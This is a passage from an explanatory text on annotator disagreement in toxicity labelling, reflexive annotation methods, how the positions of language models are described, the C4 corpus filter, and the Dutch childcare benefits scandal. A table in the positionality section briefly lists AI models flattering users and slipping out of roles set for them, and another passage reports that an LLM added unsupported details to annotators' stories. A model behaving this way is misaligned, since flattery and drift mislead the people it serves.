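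The researchers tested the model on comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard model, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, was off from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 on average. A version given only annotators' group memberships was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. Among Black annotators, for whom the standard model did especially badly, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

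Sixteen moderators of online communities composed their own juries, with 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset's implicit jury, and this changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The choice of annotators therefore matters, although the experiment can't show that the changed decisions were better. The moderator still picks the jury, and the real annotators take no part in the decision.

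The drop from 0.81 to 0.61 suggests that a person's own record is more informative than their demographic groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3 to predict each annotator's rating. One version got only the text. Another also got the annotator's age, gender, race and education. A third got the text and a number identifying the annotator, which let it learn from that person's past ratings. For annotators who appeared in the training data, demographics helped somewhat and the number helped much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the number alone.

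Demographics helped mostly for annotators whose combination of traits was unique, so the traits were identifying individuals, much as an ID number would. For annotators who were new to the model, neither demographics nor identifiers made much difference. All the annotators were American, and Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Fleisig and others found in 2023 that demographics helped more than identifiers. Still, the result is roughly what Wylie's distinction between a location and a standpoint would predict, since a demographic form records a person's social location and the developer still has to find out how she sees things from that position.

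A description of a person's values may help a model predict ratings by people who were not in its training data. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short account of the values that might explain them. A second model used this account to predict that person's other ratings. The researchers tested the method on people outside the training data, each of whom first had to rate a few items. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the ratings they were based on. Profiles also predicted ratings better than demographics did on every dataset that had both, except a survey of American opinion, where political affiliation was highly predictive. But both value profiles and annotator fingerprinting, which infers annotators' positions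 from patterns in their labels, produce guesses that the annotators don't get to correct.

Asking a language model to answer as a member of some group, instead of hiring annotators, is cheaper still. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tried this with 23 open-weight models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated annotators. Naming a group moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly when the models judged offensiveness.

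In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive they found an angry Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Both groups averaged 2.5 out of 5, but the men all chose 2 or 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. A Llama model told to answer as a woman put 84 per cent of its probability on 1 and practically none on 5, so it would almost never reproduce the rating of the woman who found the comment very offensive. Four women are too few to show how women in general would read the comment.

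### Asking annotators how their position matters

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to examine how their own position shapes a judgement while they are making it. The researchers call this reflexive annotating. They adapted the Social Identity Map, a worksheet qualitative researchers use for the same purpose, and gave it to 30 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They then interviewed five of the workers.

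The task had three tiers. In the first, workers described their ethnicity, gender and ability. In the second, they noted how each had helped or harmed them, for instance at work or in relationships. In the third, they rated the fairness of two short texts, a job advert for a secretary and an advert for skincare. They then highlighted passages in each text that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with one or more facets of their identity, and explained the connection. They could choose facets from a list or add their own.

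Workers drew on different facets of their identity for different texts. One Black woman drew on her gender when she read about the job's "male-dominated executive team", and on her ethnicity when she read the skincare advert. A form that recorded both traits at recruitment would not have shown which one she was using. Other workers imagined themselves in someone else's place, or said what they could not judge. One white man, for example, admitted that he sometimes struggled to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

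Some people changed their minds. One worker rated the job advert "very fair", then noticed on reflection that asking for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. A developer who kept only the ratings would still record the advert as very fair. The same worker wrote that the skincare advert might make people on lower incomes feel excluded, but she tagged the facet "Gender". She had also mentioned gender, as a source of pressure to look perfect, but anyone who counted only the tags would miss her point about money.

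The study had no control group, so it can't show whether thinking about identity caused the change of mind. Rereading the advert with a highlighter might have been enough to cause it. But the explanations contain information that was in neither the ratings nor the tags, which is probably the best argument for collecting them.

They could also be emotionally difficult to produce. One man found it emotional to remember his childhood experience of assimilation, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Other workers gave very little detail. One man's whole explanation was "Women". The researchers interpret such answers as a decision not to invest more effort, which is plausible, although some of these workers may have been confused or in a hurry.

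### A conversation before labelling

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) moved the reflection before the labelling and added a control group. Their procedure, AXLE, starts with a short description of a public dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants. A chatbot then asks about the annotator's relationship to the subject, one question at a time, for up to five turns. Its instructions list seven aspects of experience to explore but never name, including upbringing, language, class and disability. A language model turns the conversation into a first-person story of at least 120 words, which the annotator reviews and can reread while labelling.

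The experiment had 104 annotators and used every combination of two factors (a 2×2 design). The factors were whether annotators had the conversation and whether the researchers had recruited them for direct experience of the subject, such as being a migrant.

| | Had the conversation | Went straight to labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited for direct experience | 30 people | 22 people |
| Recruited for lack of it | 30 people | 22 people |

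Each person labelled ten posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, which gave 1,040 annotations of 30 posts. The researchers had generated the posts to be ambiguous, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Annotators rated how harmful each post was from 1 to 5, explained their rating in at least 50 words, and rated how relevant their identity or experience felt, which the researchers call identity resonance.

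| Measure | With conversation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Identity resonance (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Average entropy of a post's harm labels | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all posts | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Alpha, immigration | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Alpha, religion | 0.001 | 0.103 |
| Alpha, gender and sexuality | 0.031 | 0.130 |

People who had the conversation found the posts more relevant to themselves and more harmful. Both differences are statistically significant when each person counts once ($p$ = 0.041 and 0.029). The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5 to 17.3 per cent. Recruiting people with direct experience raised resonance but did not significantly change harm ratings. The conversation had larger effects on people recruited for their lack of direct experience, perhaps because they had other experiences to draw on.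 Some of them drew on their own class or the region they grew up in when judging the posts about gender.

With five possible labels, entropy can reach 2.32 bits, so annotators disagreed a great deal in both conditions. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than if the labels had been shuffled among the posts. The version used here counts ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. An alpha of 0.066 means that annotators disagreed 93 per cent as much as they would by chance, and 0.111 means 89 per cent. Most researchers would throw out a dataset with either figure, but these researchers had picked posts that people with different backgrounds were likely to read differently.

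### Plurality, noise or compliance

Munir and colleagues argue that the conversation brought out different valid readings of the same post. The immigration results, which came from more than half of the annotators, don't fit this argument well, because there the conversation was followed by slightly higher agreement. The other two topics had only 12 people in each condition, so their larger differences could be partly chance.

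The entropy result is more consistent, with higher entropy for 20 of the 30 posts. A small part of the gap is an artefact of group size. Small groups tend to give entropy estimates that are too low, and for immigration the researchers compared 36 people who had the conversation with 20 who did not. By a standard correction, this imbalance would produce a difference of about 0.06 bits on the immigration posts even if the conversation had no effect. Averaged over all 30 posts, that accounts for 0.02 bits of the 0.17-bit gap.

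Carelessness is an unlikely cause. People who had the conversation wrote explanations of the same length and spent about as long on each post, though length is weak evidence when everyone has to write 50 words. Random answers would also pull the average harm rating towards 3, the middle of the scale, but the average moved past 3. Annotators who have just spent ten minutes talking about migration might instead settle on one level of harm and give it to every post. That would raise entropy and lower alpha even if nobody read any particular post differently. The researchers have released their data, so someone could check whether each person's ratings varied less from post to post after the conversation.

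Compliance is harder to rule out. Annotators who have just discussed their experiences of a subject may guess that the researchers want them to find harm, or to mention those experiences. Munir and colleagues consider this possibility and treat the rise in entropy as their main evidence against it, since annotators who follow the same hint should agree more. But that holds only if nearly all of them follow it. Suppose one annotator in ten would normally call a post harmful, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If three of the other nine comply, four in ten call it harmful and entropy rises to 0.97 bits. Compliance by some annotators can therefore raise entropy just as a plurality of views would.

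The results differ by subject in a way that suggests both happened. For posts about religion alone, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread of labels stayed roughly constant, which could happen if most people followed a hint. For posts about gender alone, the average hardly changed but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so people seem to have changed their ratings in opposite directions. This is better evidence of plurality, although it comes from at most ten posts.

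The researchers also read the explanations of 24 participants. After the conversation, 51 per cent of explanations relied on the annotator's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 21 per cent without it. Some people used their own position to argue that a post was less harmful, which they are unlikely to have done to please a researcher looking for harm. But two of the twelve participants who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same stock sentence. The researchers also compared twelve of the stories with the conversations and found that five contained something the conversation did not support. An annotator who rereads such a story may be responding partly to the language model's version of her life.

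The conversation very probably changed the reasons people gave, and it probably changed some labels, but the study doesn't establish that the additional disagreement is valid. A better control group would have a conversation of the same length about something irrelevant, such as cooking. The researchers could also ask the same people to label the posts again a month later, since a real difference of view should last longer than the effect of a hint.

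Annotators can also check the explanations directly. Leonardelli and colleagues describe the VariErr dataset, for which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation supported its label, making 7,732 judgements of 1,933 explanations. A label is more likely to be a legitimate reading than a mistake if its explanation is judged to support it. AXLE's annotators already see other people's labels and explanations at the end of the session, so adding such a question would be easy. The judges would need varied backgrounds, though, because they might reject a valid reading if none of them shares the experience behind it.

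### What a training pipeline could do with the answers

Neither Arzberger and colleagues nor Munir and colleagues trained a model on their labels, so nobody knows yet whether reflexive annotation produces a better classifier. The newspaper's developer could also easily lose the results of that reflection by putting her annotators through AXLE and then taking a majority vote.

Most simply, a developer could read the explanations for contested comments and correct the labelling instructions, which requires no new kind of model. She could add what the worker noticed about "native English" to the guidelines for every later annotator.

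She could also keep each group's labels separate. In the ten-annotator example, the overall score is 0.3, but the score among people in the targeted group is 1. The newspaper could send a comment to a moderator whenever either score is above 0.5. This rule depends on who disagreed, which a single soft label doesn't record, and a person still makes the final decision. It requires far more than three annotators from each group, because three people can easily agree by chance.

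A more ambitious developer could give the model each annotator's story along with the comment. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could describe their own values instead of having a model infer them, and the AXLE stories are close to that. She could test whether the stories help by training four models, one on the comments alone and the others with stories, demographics or past ratings added, and comparing their predictions for annotators none of them had seen. The AXLE dataset is too small for this comparison. It includes 600 labels from people who had the conversation, and Sorensen and colleagues found their own results noisy on datasets with fewer than 10,000 ratings.

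Even if the stories predicted labels very well, the newspaper would still have to choose whose predicted judgement decides whether a comment stays up. Jury learning makes that choice visible, but it doesn't determine who should sit on the jury.

### Privacy and emotional work

The details that make an annotator's answers useful can also identify her. In one of the datasets Orlikowski and colleagues used, only one annotator was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. A story about where an annotator grew up and how her neighbours treated her would narrow the list of possible people much faster. Arzberger and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough, because someone can combine harmless details to reveal a sensitive one. Munir and colleagues delete the workers' platform IDs and review the stories before releasing them. This is sensible, but reviewing stories from thousands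 of annotators would be slow.

A developer may not need to keep individual stories. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into groups with similar values and gave the model only a description of each group. On two of their four large datasets, the model predicted ratings about as well from eight group descriptions as from individual profiles. Grouping worked less well on the other two, one of which was about hate speech, so a newspaper that protected its annotators this way would probably lose some accuracy.

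One study paid annotators £9 an hour, and the other paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. An hourly rate doesn't account for how much more distressing it is to remember racist abuse than to label photographs of shoes. Many platforms pay by the task, so the extra time this work takes may also be unpaid, and annotators usually have little power to object. The emotional work is also unevenly distributed, because the people whose experience developers most want are often those with the worst memories of the subject. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends that annotators from targeted communities review content about those communities, but warns against shifting the burden of moderation onto the people such content harms most.

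Cost is another reason to use these methods sparingly. The workers in Arzberger's study took 32 minutes on average to judge two texts, at a cost of £2.40 a text. At that rate, three such judgements on each of 10,000 comments would cost £72,000, although annotators would need to complete the first two tiers only once. The newspaper could begin with ordinary labels and invite annotators to reflect only on comments they disagree about. It would also have to check a sample of the comments they agree on, because the first round can't reveal disagreement from a group that had no annotators in it. Some annotators may prefer to discuss such comments in a group instead of answering a chatbot alone. Whichever method the newspaper uses, it should tell annotators beforehand what it will ask and how long it will keep their answers, let them skip any question, and pay them in full even if they write only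 one word.

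## Describing the position of a trained model

Once the newspaper's developer has trained a classifier on such labels, she will want to know how often it is wrong. But there may be no correct label for the comment that three of her ten annotators found harmful. She can still ask whose judgements the classifier reproduces. Cambo and Gergle proposed that data scientists describe this as model positionality, the social and cultural position of a model relative to the people who build it, label its data and use it. Their methods, which they call computational reflexivity, use computation to help data scientists examine their own position and the model's when a project has more labels than anyone can read.

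### Annotator fingerprinting

To describe a model's position among annotators, a developer has to compare how they label comments. Annotator fingerprinting does this by comparing how they treat similar comments. This is useful on large projects, where two annotators rarely see the same comments and it is therefore hard to measure how often they agree.

A topic model first finds sets of words that tend to occur together and describes each comment as a mixture of these topics. Cambo and Gergle used 13. For each annotator, the developer adds up the mixtures of all the comments that person gave the same label. This produces a table, the fingerprint, with a row for each topic and a column for each label. She then writes two people's tables out as lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

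$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two people spread their labels over the topics in the same proportions. A classifier labels comments too, so she can compute its fingerprint in the same way.

Cambo and Gergle tried this on 159,686 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Each comment had ratings from ten of the 3,591 annotators, on a scale from very toxic to very healthy. Clustering software found two main groups of annotators, one of 1,730 people and one of 900. The larger group tended to rate swearing and insults as toxic, while the smaller one seemed to tolerate them from an editor who was trying to improve an article. In one comment, an editor tells another to shut up and calls them a racist for dismissing the Chinese context of acupuncture. The larger group rated it very toxic and the smaller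 one healthy.

On a measure of how distinct groups are, the two clusters scored 0.37, and groups based on demographic traits scored below 0.02. The comparison favours the clusters, because the software grouped people with similar fingerprints and left about 960 annotators out of both clusters. But the low demographic scores suggest that age, gender and education reveal little about how these people labelled.

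Cambo also labelled 97 comments to see what position a data scientist would have. Cambo's position was inside the larger group but nearer its edge than Cambo expected. Cambo attributed this to comments in which an editor repeats someone's abuse to complain about it, which also cause problems for the newspaper's filter. Fingerprints are poorly suited to this problem because the abuse and the complaint share many words and so have similar topics.

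Cambo and Gergle then added simple classifiers to the map. Changing the setting that controls how closely a classifier fits its training data could move it from one group towards the other, even when the labels stayed the same. The classifiers that best predicted each comment's most common label, which a developer would normally choose, landed where there were few annotators, so such a model may not agree with anyone in particular. Cambo and Gergle present this cautiously because a flat map distorts the distances between fingerprints.

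Fingerprints don't record why people chose their labels, so a developer who wants the reasons still has to ask, as Arzberger and colleagues did.

### Comparing models with groups of people

Fingerprinting describes a model's position relative to the annotators a company happened to hire. For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues recruited a broader group of volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The volunteers, 1,096 people from 87 countries, gave 16,299 ratings of 600 items from existing datasets. Half the items were everyday acts to rate for social acceptability, such as telling a woman what to do, and half were possible hate speech.

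For each group $g$, such as people with a college education, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item $i$ to get $\bar y_{g,i}$. They then correlated these averages with the model's outputs $m_i$:

$$r_g = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(\bar y_{g,i}-\bar y_g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\bar y_{g,i}-\bar y_g)^2}}$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\bar y_g$ are averages over all the items. The correlation is 1 if the model's ratings are an increasing linear function of the group's. A constant difference doesn't affect it, so a model that rated every act one point more harshly than a group would still score 1.

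Santy and colleagues concluded that datasets and models aligned mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and least with groups such as nonbinary people and non-native speakers of English. There were exceptions. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, correlated less with white people than with any other ethnic group. The results for GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on social acceptability were also mixed:

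| Where people had lived longest | Number of ratings | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.47 |

The difference between the groups' correlations may partly reflect how many ratings each group supplied. With 300 items, the English-speaking average for each item rests on about 28 ratings and the African-Islamic average on about one, and one person's rating is a noisy measure of a group's view. If GPT-4's true correlation with both groups' views were 0.75, and any two members of the same group correlated at 0.4, the measured correlations would be about 0.73 for the English-speaking group and 0.47 for the African-Islamic group, almost exactly the figures in the table. Group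 size can't explain everything, because the Baltic and Confucian correlations are high despite few ratings. But the study is weaker evidence of a Western position than its headline suggests. A fairer version would use the same number of raters from every group, perhaps ten per item.

### Measurements of current models

More recent studies have mostly given language models questionnaires written for people. The Economist gave 25 frontier models the World Values Survey, which researchers have used since 1981 to compare beliefs across countries. The magazine's reason, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), was that a model's values matter most when a question has no factually correct answer, such as what to include in a news summary. Condensed concepts' *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models* explains that the survey map has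 one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. Most models fell in the self-expression half, and The Economist concluded that their values are very different from most people's.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On average, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 adults had. A second questionnaire covered 119 possible positions, and the models agreed with one another on roughly half of them. For example, all of them described the social and political order as unjust, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese models, endorsed collectivism.

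The researchers also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. On three of the four scales, the earlier version scored within the human range and the later one scored below it. This suggests that the assistant training, rather than the web text, produced the gloom, though the comparison covers only one pair of models from 2024.

The language of the question also affects a model's answers. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 items from the World Values Survey to four models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model, so anyone reporting a model's position has to say which language they used.

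Santy and colleagues covered older models than these studies do, but their ratings of specific acts and posts are closer to practical use than a questionnaire is. A newspaper choosing a model as a moderator learns little from questionnaire answers in which the model describes the world as unsafe.

### The positionality matrix

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, want people to ask of a language model "who is speaking, from where?". They answer that its position is laminar, meaning that people build it in layers, each inheriting something from the one below. For each of the six layers in their matrix, they consider the makers' own position, the behaviour the makers intend, and the enacted behaviour, which is what actually happens.

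| Layer | Makers | Intended behaviour | Enacted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| World of texts | Authors who mostly never thought of a model | To reach their own readers | Satire and lies alongside facts |
| Corpus | People who choose sources and filters | To include some text and exclude the rest | Missing dialects, dated knowledge |
| Training and fine-tuning | Annotators, safety teams | To follow a published specification | Flattery, lapses from the specification |
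| System prompt | Product teams | To set an identity and tone, usually in secret | A model that slips out of its role |
| Application | Interface designers, the firm's clients | To signal how far to trust an answer | Reliance that doesn't track accuracy |
| Conversation | The user | To get help, or to make the model play a part | Drift over a long exchange |

Makers often try to smooth over what they inherit, such as by training a model to be respectful after it has learned from text that is not. Murray-Rust and colleagues call it a rupture when the inherited material shows anyway, as when a model reproduces passages from its training data. They also note that published statements about makers mostly describe those with the least power, such as annotators, while the companies that sell the models write about their corporate values.

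### The C4 filter

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a well-documented example at the corpus layer. Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google made this collection of English web pages from an April 2019 crawl. To remove offensive language, they discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without this step and found that the list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

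The makers' column is the hardest to fill because Dodge and colleagues studied the text, not the people. They report that somebody originally wrote the list to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A mistaken entry there makes a user type a few more characters, but in C4 it removes a whole page from the dataset.

The filter was meant to exclude hateful, obscene and sexual text. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the discarded pages by subject and found that only 31 per cent were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of discarded pages and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the pages mentioning these words were therefore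 ones the filter was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

They also used a program to estimate each page's dialect. The filter removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. These figures are rough because the program was trained on tweets and census data. They describe the language of a page, not the race of its author.

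African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the finished corpus. If the filter removed 42 per cent of it, its share beforehand was only about 0.11 per cent, so dropping the filter would have restored very little. Most of the shortage must come from the crawl, the other filters, or a dialect-detection program that fails to recognise African American English on ordinary web pages. An engineer who wanted a model to handle the dialect well would have to find more text written in it.

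Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any models to check. They published a version of C4 without the word filter, so a developer could train the same model on both versions and compare the results.

Later corpus builders knew about the problem. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes a large multilingual model, cites the C4 result as a case of filtering that harmed marginalised groups. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) instead used a list of web addresses to handle adult content. Schools normally use that list to control internet access, so it too was written for another purpose.

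### "Bias" or "position"

Murray-Rust and colleagues object to the term "bias" because it means deviation from a standard that people often leave unstated. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82 per cent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition. Sometimes there is no agreed standard to deviate from. No universal definition of a real name exists, for example, so a social network that requires "real names" has to take a position on which names count. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, disagrees with them about much else but makes the same complaint. He points out that a model may look politically biased because it rejects a falsehood.

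The C4 case, however, shows how much can be described as "bias," without the term "position." Dodge and colleagues compared removal rates across dialects, an ordinary measure of unequal treatment. Santy and colleagues use both terms, but their correlations still measure deviation from a standard, a separate one for each group. "Bias" also has legal uses that "position" lacks. A rejected job applicant has to show that an employer broke a rule, and a subtle account of the hiring model's position won't help her much to do that.

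The word "position" can make a model's mistake sound like an opinion. If a classifier labels a friendly greeting in dialect as a threat, the label is wrong, and the developer should fix the classifier.

The word "bias" seems best where people can name a standard and defend it, as they can for false alarms at an airport scanner. "Position" is more useful for a news summary or a comment that informed people judge differently. The term also discourages developers from calling a system unbiased when they have only made it agree with a majority.

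### Whether a model can have a position

In feminist theory, a position belongs to someone who can answer for it, and people have to work to achieve a standpoint in Wylie's sense. A model has no life to reflect on and loses nothing by being wrong. Murray-Rust and colleagues agree that models fail key requirements for having a position, including that the speaker owns it and faces consequences for it. They still use the word "position" because people treat a chatbot's output as if someone had said it, and often believe it more than they should. They ask why models get too much credit, which reverses the standpoint theorists' question of why marginalised people get too little credit for what they know.

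They also consider whether it is wrong to take a concept made by and for marginalised people and apply it to corporate machinery. They reply that they use the concept to criticise the machinery. This is reasonable as long as nobody goes on to say that a model has a standpoint, since in Wylie's terms it has at most a location.

A language model may not have a single location either. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, argue that a model contains many perspectives and that the context determines which one appears. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which the framing accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political test. Lopez-Sola and colleagues, however, found that a model's answers changed little when they repeated a questionnaire. Telling the model that it was a philosopher hardly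 affected its basic beliefs about the world, though telling it that it was a tax accountant moved its answers to a second questionnaire towards hierarchical authority. Some answers are evidently more stable than others, so a description of a model's position should give the version, the language, the instructions and the questions.

### The view from everywhere

Neuman thinks language models might offer a kind of impartiality that no person can. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of a society without knowing their own class, race or sex, so that nobody could favour themselves, but people can't really forget who they are. A language model has no class or sex to forget, and it has learned from the writing of many people who have both. Neuman suggests that it may therefore approach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than setting them aside. He calls the result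 a "view from everywhere".

He presents this as a hypothesis and says a model might also sound impartial because it averages its sources, repeats the views of educated professionals, or uses phrases that annotators rewarded. He also warns that literate, affluent people produce more of the text. *The Third Ambition* (Neuman and Coleman, 2026), which he co-wrote, calls models "condensates" of human expression and concedes that the text overrepresents Western and English-language sources. Dodge and colleagues found that about half the C4 pages they located were on servers in the United States, while India, with its very large English-speaking population, had 3.4 per cent as many as the United States. Some Indian websites use American servers, but probably not enough to close that gap.

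Neuman proposes to test the hypothesis by inventing groups with unfamiliar names, such as Orins and Belans, and checking whether a model still protects whichever group is worst off. This is a good test of consistency, but a model trained only on the writings of Western liberals could pass it easily, so passing would not show that the model's view came from everywhere. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that the supposed everywhere is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Haraway had made much the same objection to relativists.

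### Whether the term excuses the makers

A sentence such as "the model has a Western position" leaves out the people who gave the model that position. It suggests that the position arose on its own, and a company could print it in its documentation without changing anything. The word "bias" has some of the same weakness, but it at least implies that somebody ought to fix the problem.

The matrix partly guards against this because every layer has a column for the makers. But the column is only useful if someone fills it in, and companies disclose the least about the people with the most control. A chain of six layers also lets each company blame the other five, and describing the layers isn't enough to decide who should answer for the result.

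As with researchers' positionality statements, naming the decisions behind a position is more useful than naming only the position. An engineer can question and reverse a step described as "we discarded every page containing a word from this list", but she can't act on "C4 has a White-aligned position". If readers of different backgrounds rate 300 comments and the newspaper's filter turns out to match older readers best, its developer should publish that result. She should also say that she took her comments from an archive with few young writers, and that she and the editor chose the score at which the filter acts.

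## Analysing power and intersecting disadvantage

The newspaper's developer can publish the decisions behind her filter, but a reader may still ask why she got to make them. Power analysis means asking who sets a system's goals, who gains from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can change or stop it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a better case for learning this analysis, because parents who rely on the state to help pay for childcare can't go elsewhere, while a reader who dislikes the answers can comment on another website.

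### The matrix of domination

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins uses the phrase "matrix of domination" for the way a society organises racism, sexism, class exploitation and other forms of oppression so that they work together. She divides the matrix into four domains of power. The structural domain consists of laws, policies and institutions. The disciplinary domain consists of the bureaucratic routines that manage people, such as inspection and surveillance. The hegemonic domain, which some writers call cultural, consists of ideas that make the arrangement seem natural or deserved. The interpersonal domain is how people treat one another day to day.

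Mirsch and colleagues apply the four domains of power to a German job-placement model that might rate a Black migrant woman's language as poor and label her as having "low integration potential". In the structural domain, an institution has made language a seemingly neutral condition for work. In the disciplinary domain, the model marks down her accent or her switching between languages. In the hegemonic domain, the "proficient speaker" is pictured as white and native-born. In the interpersonal domain, a caseworker sees the score and expects less of her. Mirsch and colleagues add that some jobs do require good German, so an analyst has to look at the particular job before calling the requirement unjust.

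A team can ask the questions about goals, gains, errors and control in each of the four domains, which makes the team less likely to examine only the software.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a benefit towards childcare costs and checks later whether they qualified. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) describes how the office unfairly targeted 26,000 families over suspected fraud, a practice that came to light in 2019. Already marginalised families suffered disproportionately, particularly people with dual nationality. The paper connects this to the welfare system's longer history of disregarding Black single mothers of Surinamese descent.

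The Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. In 2020 the country's data protection regulator found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Ministers and members of parliament set the goal. They wanted the tax office to be tough on benefit fraud, especially after news reports in 2013 about gangs who claimed Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians. The model therefore searched for applications likely to be wrong. The office could have used much of the same data to find and help parents who were about to make a mistake.

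The parents flagged by the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits had little influence over the model's goal. People without Dutch nationality were more likely to get a high risk score, and parents on low incomes received larger benefits, so they had more to repay.

For years the tax office demanded the whole year's benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this practice until October 2019. So although every parent could appeal, she could prove that her mistake was trivial and still lose.

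Officials who checked high-scoring applications could clear a family, but they were not shown how the score was reached. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017 but could only make recommendations. Ministers had the power to stop the practice. They resigned over it in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government.

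| Domain | What it contained in this case | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Benefit law and the practice of reclaiming a whole year's payment | Parliament, ministers and the Council of State |
| Disciplinary | Risk scores, checks and repayment demands | Managers at the tax office |
| Hegemonic | The belief that fraud was widespread and that foreigners were behind it | Politicians and journalists, among others |
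| Interpersonal | An official treating a parent who asks for help as a suspect | The official and her manager |

A developer at the tax office could have changed the risk scores, which are only part of one row.

### What a fairness audit alone would have missed

If an auditor had tested the model before the scandal broke, she would probably have noticed the nationality indicator, and could have shown that people without Dutch nationality got higher scores. This might have spared many families.

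But the tax office could then have removed the indicator, retrained the model and invited her back. If the new model had flagged 1,000 families in each of two groups, and staff had found a mistake in 600 applications from each, its precision would have been 60 per cent for both groups and it would have passed.

In 550 of those 600 cases the mistake is a missing signature, and the tax office demands €8,000 from each family. The auditor counts these families as correct predictions. The auditor's figures leave out the €4.4 million that the office reclaims from them in each group, and don't distinguish a family that can pay from one that loses its home. The auditor would also miss decisions made without the model, such as when investigators sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used a childcare agency they suspected.

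Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". This claim is slightly too strong for the Dutch case, because a high score could expose a family to the repayment rule. But the auditor would have learned more about the harm by reading 20 of the letters parents received than by calculating another error rate.

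### Three limits of fairness definitions

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explain more generally why a harmful system can pass. They concentrate on a common definition of fairness called predictive parity. Let $W=1$ mean that the algorithm selects someone, let $A$ be that person's group, and let $M$ be "merit", which here means whatever the decision-maker is looking for. Predictive parity requires

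$$E[M \mid W=1, A=1] = E[M \mid W=1, A=0]$$

so that the people selected from each group have the same average merit. For an employer, merit is productivity. For the Dutch tax office it was a mistake in the application, and equal precision is predictive parity for a yes-or-no measure of this kind.

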